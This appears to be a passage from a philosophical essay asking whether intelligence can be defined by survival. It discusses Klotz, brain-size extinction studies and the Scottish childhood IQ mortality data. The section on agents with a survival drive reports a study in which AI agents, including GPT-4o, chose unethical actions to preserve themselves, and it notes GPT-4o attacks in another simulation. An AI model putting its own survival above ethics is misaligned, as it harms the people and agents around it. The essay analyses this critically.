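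Survival illustrates his point. A programmer might describe survival for a rabbit as keeping its energy above zero and avoiding foxes. A simulated rabbit could do both for ever by sitting next to grass that regrows every ten steps, in a corner the simulated fox never enters. A real rabbit also faces cold, disease, traps and dangers the programmer never thought of. Adding some of these would improve the description, but it would still be incomplete.

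Bruiger also argues that there can't be a fixed test for general intelligence, because someone could design a test to defeat any given agent. This conclusion is too strong. Every runner has some course she can't finish, such as one that crosses a lake too wide for her to swim, but a 100-metre race still measures something about her speed. The argument does show that no single test covers everything. That counts against a survival test as much as any other, since for every organism there is some danger that would kill it.

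The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson has called for a theory of tasks, which would classify tasks by their features and let testers compare results across them. A tester might use such a theory to work out how much harder one danger is to avoid than another, but she couldn't use it to decide how many points each danger should be worth.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that any choice of problems biases the result, though he doesn't claim that people can't formalise tasks. Each test therefore adds some evidence, but none is conclusive. He also considers comparison more basic than measurement, since a tester may be able to tell which of two systems is more intelligent without a unit of intelligence. A system's "IQ" could then be the percentage of other systems it beats, which would change as testers added new systems.

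Wang distinguishes a system's skill at a given moment from the rate at which its skill grows with experience, and considers the rate closer to intelligence. A survival test could apply this idea by measuring how much longer an agent survives from one life to the next. If one simulated agent lasts 900 steps in each of five lives, and another lasts 100, 250, 400, 550 and 700, the second would score higher because it is improving, even though the first always survives longer. This method only works in a simulation, where agents can start again after dying. With a real animal, a tester would have to look at how it learns from near misses.

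### Examples in place of a goal

A tester could also rely on examples of right action instead of trying to state the goal. Judges in common-law countries do something similar when they decide a new case by following earlier ones. A system would receive a record of good conduct and, in each new situation, do whatever best continued the record. Its intelligence would be its ability to go on doing the same thing when circumstances changed.

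All the ancestors of every animal alive today lived long enough to reproduce, so a record of their behaviour could provide examples of how to survive without anyone naming survival as the goal. But the ancestors also did many things that made no difference to their survival, and the record doesn't show which things mattered. It also contains only what worked in past conditions. The dodo's ancestors on Mauritius had no large predators to fear, so staying calm around unfamiliar animals was safe until sailors arrived.

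Examples of good decisions also fit more than one policy, just as the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit more than one rule. To score how well a system has followed the examples in a new case, the tester therefore has to judge which decision would be right, and that requires the standard of success the examples were meant to replace.

### Agents with a survival drive

If a tester writes down a survival score, developers may train agents to raise it. Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, give some idea of what this could encourage. They gave three agents a drive for self-preservation in a text adventure game, where a language model wrote increasingly challenging scenes. One agent used the language model GPT-4o. The other two reasoned with probabilities, one of them optimised by artificial evolution. After the games, the researchers scored how ethical the agents' decisions had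 been. As the danger increased, the agents ignored ethical considerations and chose unethical actions.

Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that designing agents to put survival first makes unethical behaviour more likely. The result depends partly on the game, because an agent with a survival drive has little choice in a scene where only a cruel action is safe. It also doesn't show that the problem is specific to survival, since an agent driven to keep a treasure might behave just as badly when thieves came near.

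Leaving survival out of an agent's instructions does not guarantee better behaviour, as GPT-4o's attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation showed. But a score that counts only survival gives developers a reason to keep such behaviour whenever it helps an agent survive. A tester could subtract points for harming others, but would then have to decide how much harm a longer life is worth.

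## Whether valuing intelligence assumes that it helps us survive

People may also value intelligence because they believe it helps those who have it survive. Klotz thinks a similar assumption lies behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence. In Klotz's account, people see how far humans have spread, conclude that general intelligence is the most successful strategy evolution has produced, and infer that machines with it would be just as valuable. Klotz argues that nobody has established that general intelligence is that successful.

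Klotz accepts most of the evidence for the usual view. Humans live in deserts, tundra and tropical forests, and their numbers have grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to over eight billion. But 70,000 years is a short time for evolution, and Klotz thinks that people judge success by what they happen to do well. He suggests that a cheetah that could reason about evolution might decide that speed was the most valuable trait. He proposes judging success by how long a lineage persists instead, because this standard applies to any species, with or without a brain.

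### The age of the horseshoe crab

Our species is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Neither has anything like general intelligence, so a lineage can last a very long time without it. Klotz also thinks the record raises the question of whether intelligence shortens a lineage's life, but this comparison does little to answer it.

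The figure for humans covers one species, while the figure for horseshoe crabs covers a group of related genera. Humans also had ancestors 450 million years ago, as did every other living thing. Klotz could reply that only the last 300,000 years count, because those ancestors weren't generally intelligent. But a trait that appeared recently can't have a long record yet, so its short record doesn't show that it will disappear sooner than an older trait.

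Klotz acknowledges that his examples are also survivors, and that many simple lineages died out. Suppose 1,000 lineages without general intelligence each have a 1% chance of lasting 450 million years, while a single lineage with it has a 5% chance. About ten of the lineages without it will last, and the intelligent one probably won't. Someone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that intelligence was useless, although it made survival five times as likely.

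### Large brains in birds and mammals

Biologists can avoid relying on one case by comparing many species. They usually use brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in for intelligence.

Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, tested the idea that a large brain protects an animal by helping it respond flexibly to new dangers. They compared 224 species from polar, temperate and tropical regions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007). Birds with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates, which fits the idea. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* supports this result and notes a similar correlation in mammals, but it also says that several mechanisms could explain the link. Long life might even favor the evolution of large brains, since an animal that lives longer has more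 time to benefit from a brain that is slow to grow.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied extinction risk in 474 mammal species. They scored each species from 0 to 4 by its place on an international list of species at risk, then used a statistical method that separates the direct and indirect effects of brain size. In the full sample, larger brains were linked to greater risk only through slower breeding. Among primates, however, the link remained even after allowing for slow breeding.

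For most of these mammals, then, the danger seems to come from growing a large brain rather than from thinking with it. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains had 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for small ones. Klotz believes that artificial general intelligence would inherit the liabilities of biological intelligence, but software has no pregnancy or weaning, so it wouldn't inherit this one.

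Slow breeding is especially dangerous for species that people hunt. If hunters kill 20% of a population each year, a species that could otherwise grow by 50% a year recovers, while one that could grow by only 10% declines. The link between slow breeding and risk held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It didn't appear among 40 species that are losing habitat but aren't exploited, though that group may be too small to show it.

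The study measures present danger, much of it from human activity, and includes no extinct species. Research on extinct mammals has found a different pattern. University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's study of extinctions among 224 carnivore species between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their size were much less likely to die out in a given period. Doubling brain size considerably lowered the odds of extinction for a weasel-sized animal but made little difference for the largest tenth of species. Abelson had earlier found the opposite among living mammals, and he suggests that human pressure now outweighs any advantage a large brain gives.

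*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the Late Quaternary. After statistical adjustment, the living species had brains 53% larger on average. Researchers usually blame those extinctions on human hunting or climate change. If hunting was the main cause, large brains may have helped animals survive early hunters, even if they no longer help enough today.

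These two studies use Klotz's preferred standard, the persistence of species, and their results are evidence against his view. If he objected that weasels lack general intelligence, and so their brains are weak evidence about ours, the same objection would apply to nearly all the living mammals in the study he relies on.

Klotz's claim that large brains help individuals and endanger species is plausible for living mammals. But Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues report that large brains apparently don't raise extinction risk in birds, perhaps because other adults help the mother raise her young. Parrots may be a partial exception. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* finds that larger-brained species live longer, and notes that longer-lived parrots are more often at risk of extinction.

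A species' persistence can also depend on the intelligence of other species nearby. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) examined fossils from the last four million years. Large carnivores died out faster as the brains of early humans and their relatives grew, though the extinctions also correlated with changes in vegetation. If those early humans were responsible, a measure of intelligence based on persistence would have lowered the carnivores' scores because another species had become more intelligent.

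### The asteroid

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species disappeared, including every dinosaur except the birds. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. The surviving mammals had modest brains, and their descendants evolved larger ones only later, as they took over the places the dinosaurs had left. Klotz concludes that intelligence helps a lineage exploit new opportunities rather than survive a catastrophe.

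He finds it telling that intelligence isn't on palaeontologists' lists of what helped species survive. But he also says that the analyses he cites don't include it as a variable. They therefore can't show that intelligence made no difference, just as a study of car crashes that didn't record drivers' reaction times couldn't show that reaction times made no difference.

Also, no animal of the time could have foreseen the asteroid, let alone deflected it or stored food for the dark years that followed. Klotz grants this and replies that a more advanced intelligence is untested. That is correct, but it isn't evidence that such an intelligence would fail. The asteroid shows that somewhat cleverer reptiles had no obvious advantage over somewhat duller ones, but it doesn't show what a species with science could do.

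### Dangers that intelligence creates

Klotz's most original claim is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of the species that uses it. He calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. They may now also be able to destroy themselves with engineered diseases. He thinks the danger is inherent in general intelligence, because the understanding that lets a species cure a disease also lets it make one.

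Klotz's "only" is too strong if it covers any way a species can ruin its own surroundings. People introduced reindeer to St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea in 1944. The reindeer multiplied, ate most of the lichen they needed in winter, and nearly all died, but reindeer elsewhere were unaffected. Klotz's claim is easier to defend if he means that no other species has acquired the power to destroy itself everywhere at once.

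He goes further and suggests that such power may be a "rapid and predictable" consequence of general intelligence. The example of one species isn't enough to establish that. Humans may have reached nuclear weapons unusually quickly or may be unusually bad at living with them, and they haven't yet died out.

Intelligence can also reduce danger, which Klotz considers the best objection to his view. Its overall effect depends on the size of the risks it removes and creates. Suppose that natural disasters give a species a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each century. If intelligence prevented all of these disasters but created a new risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the species would be ten times as likely to go extinct. If natural risks are this low, removing them helps little, and even a fairly small new risk would outweigh the benefit. But nobody knows how large the new risk is, and the species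 might learn to reduce it.

### Usefulness and worth in itself

Even if Klotz were right about every risk, intelligence would have failed only by the standard of persistence. He chose that standard because it doesn't favour brains, but it still assumes a view of what counts as success. Other biological standards favour different organisms. Plants make up most of the Earth's living matter, insects have about 200 times as many species as mammals, and humans change their surroundings more than any other species.

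Klotz argues that persistence is more basic than these because an extinct species can't achieve anything further. That makes persistence necessary for success, but it needn't be the right measure of success. A restaurant has to stay open to serve good food, but the oldest restaurant isn't necessarily the best.

Many people value intelligence because it is useful, as when a doctor diagnoses a strange rash or software translates a letter from a landlord. Klotz replies that people usually justify building intelligent machines by saying they would solve pressing problems and improve human welfare, and that this is itself a claim about survival. Some of those problems do threaten survival, but most improvements in welfare have little to do with how long humanity lasts. A cure for migraine, for example, would be worth having even if it did nothing for humanity's survival.

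Intelligence may also be valuable in itself, or make possible things that are, such as understanding a proof or composing a quartet. Klotz partly grants this, but asks whether these goods outweigh the risk of extinction. The question is reasonable, because extinction would end these goods too. But answering it requires weighing survival against other things, so survival can't be the only standard of value. A person can therefore value intelligence without assuming that it helps us survive, and can consistently keep valuing it after learning that it doesn't.

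### Childhood IQ and later deaths

Among humans, strong evidence links intelligence to longer life. On 4 June 1947, nearly every schoolchild in Scotland born in 1936 took a 45-minute test of verbal and other reasoning. For *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (2017), Calvin, Batty and colleagues traced 65,765 of them through official records until the end of 2015, by which time 25,979 had died and the survivors were about 79.

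Calvin and colleagues report hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups over the same period. A ratio of 0.75 for 15 extra IQ points means that children who scored 15 points higher later died of a given cause at three quarters of the rate.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for 15 extra IQ points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
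| Injury | 0.81 |
| Cancers related to smoking | 0.82 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
| Suicide | 0.87 (uncertain) |
| Other cancers | 0.96 (uncertain) |

*Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) reports a ratio of 0.80 for deaths from all causes in the same generation of Scots. Risk fell steadily as scores rose across the whole range, so the result doesn't come only from children with very low scores. The result also isn't limited to Scotland. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* reports that over 20 studies have had similar findings.

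Children from richer homes might both score better and live longer. Calvin and colleagues checked this in a smaller sample with information about the father's job, overcrowding at home and absence from school. Adjusting for these factors weakened the link between test scores and the main causes of death by only 7% to 26%. Most of the link must therefore have other explanations, and researchers have proposed several that could all be partly true.

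People who score higher on intelligence tests are less likely to smoke and more likely to quit if they do. They may understand medical advice better, and they tend to get safer jobs. In a second Scottish sample, allowing for smoking weakened the link between scores and mortality by 12% to 27% for most causes of death, and by half for lung cancer. Adding social position and self-rated health weakened it by 27% to 65%. If these explanations are right, intelligence helps people survive, partly through the choices they make.

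Another proposal is that a high score and a long life are both signs of a body in good working order. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* fits this idea, because reaction time predicts death about as well as IQ does, even though reacting quickly to a signal takes little reasoning. Some evidence from twins also suggests that the same genes may affect both intelligence and lifespan. If this is the main explanation, intelligence predicts survival without doing much to cause it.

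The size of the link also depends on the time and place. Calvin and colleagues think it could be weaker in later generations, because fewer people smoke or breathe toxic dust at work. In Sweden, men who scored higher on intelligence tests when they were conscripted were more likely to develop skin cancer. Calvin and colleagues found no significant link between intelligence and skin cancer in Scotland, perhaps because their subjects grew up before cheap flights to hot countries.

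Longer life doesn't mean more descendants, either. Hutter says intelligence once helped our ancestors survive and have more offspring, but more intelligent people now tend to have fewer children. A measure based on reproduction could therefore rank the Scottish children quite differently from one based on lifespan.

### What a definition should leave open

Researchers had to follow these children for 68 years to learn whether those with higher scores would live longer. They could have found no such link, as they did for deaths from cancers such as breast and prostate cancer. If intelligence meant the ability to survive, the link would be true by definition, and they would not have needed death certificates to establish it.

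Klotz asks whether general intelligence might shorten the life of a species. If intelligence meant a species' ability to survive, he would be asking whether the ability to survive might prevent a species from surviving. His question makes sense even if his answer is wrong, so a definition that makes the question contradictory probably doesn't capture the ordinary concept of intelligence.

Klotz's own definition causes him a similar difficulty. He says that to call a system intelligent is to judge how well it deals with its situation. A species that wiped itself out would have dealt with its situation very badly. By this definition, it would have lacked intelligence when it mattered most, so its intelligence could hardly be to blame. His argument works only with the other meaning he gives the term, flexible thinking across many kinds of problem.

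One might go further and say that a definition shouldn't guarantee that intelligence benefits whoever has it in any way. Suppose two people apply to keep a shop's accounts, and the owner hires the one who plainly couldn't think up a fraud. The cleverer applicant misses out on the job because she is clever. More thought can also make a decision worse before it makes it better. An investor might gain £10 by considering one fact about a company, lose £10 by considering two, and gain £20 by considering all three.

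Legg and Hutter's definition allows such cases in a single environment. Across all environments together, though, it counts the agent that collects more reward as the more intelligent one. If investors like the second one collected less reward overall than those who had thought less, the definition would rank them as less intelligent. A defender can accept this and say that a little extra thought sometimes makes an agent less intelligent. Someone who finds that odd could instead define intelligence by processes such as planning and abstraction, and leave it to research to find out when those processes help.

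Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition also settles a question in advance, namely whether the ability to reach goals helps an agent reach them. But that question is less important, because few people need to investigate it. Epidemiologists and biologists already study whether intelligence helps people or species survive, and the definition leaves that question open.

Someone who defines intelligence by survival can reply that the Scottish finding is still a discovery about the test. The children's scores turned out to reflect their ability to survive, as a doctor might learn that grip strength reflects general health. Similarly, biologists commonly define fitness as an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce, so it is no surprise that fitter organisms usually leave more offspring. But biologists still discover what makes an organism fit, such as white fur in snow and brown fur in woodland.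 Bruiger could likewise say that research shows which traits make an organism intelligent, and that human cleverness may turn out to be one of them only in some conditions.

This position is consistent, and it can even make sense of Klotz's worry, as a worry that human cleverness isn't as intelligent as we thought. But researchers would then need a new word for what the Scottish children showed in those 45 minutes, so that they could ask how much it adds to the ability to survive. "Intelligence" is already the word for what the children showed, and biologists already use "fitness" for most of what the ability to survive covers.
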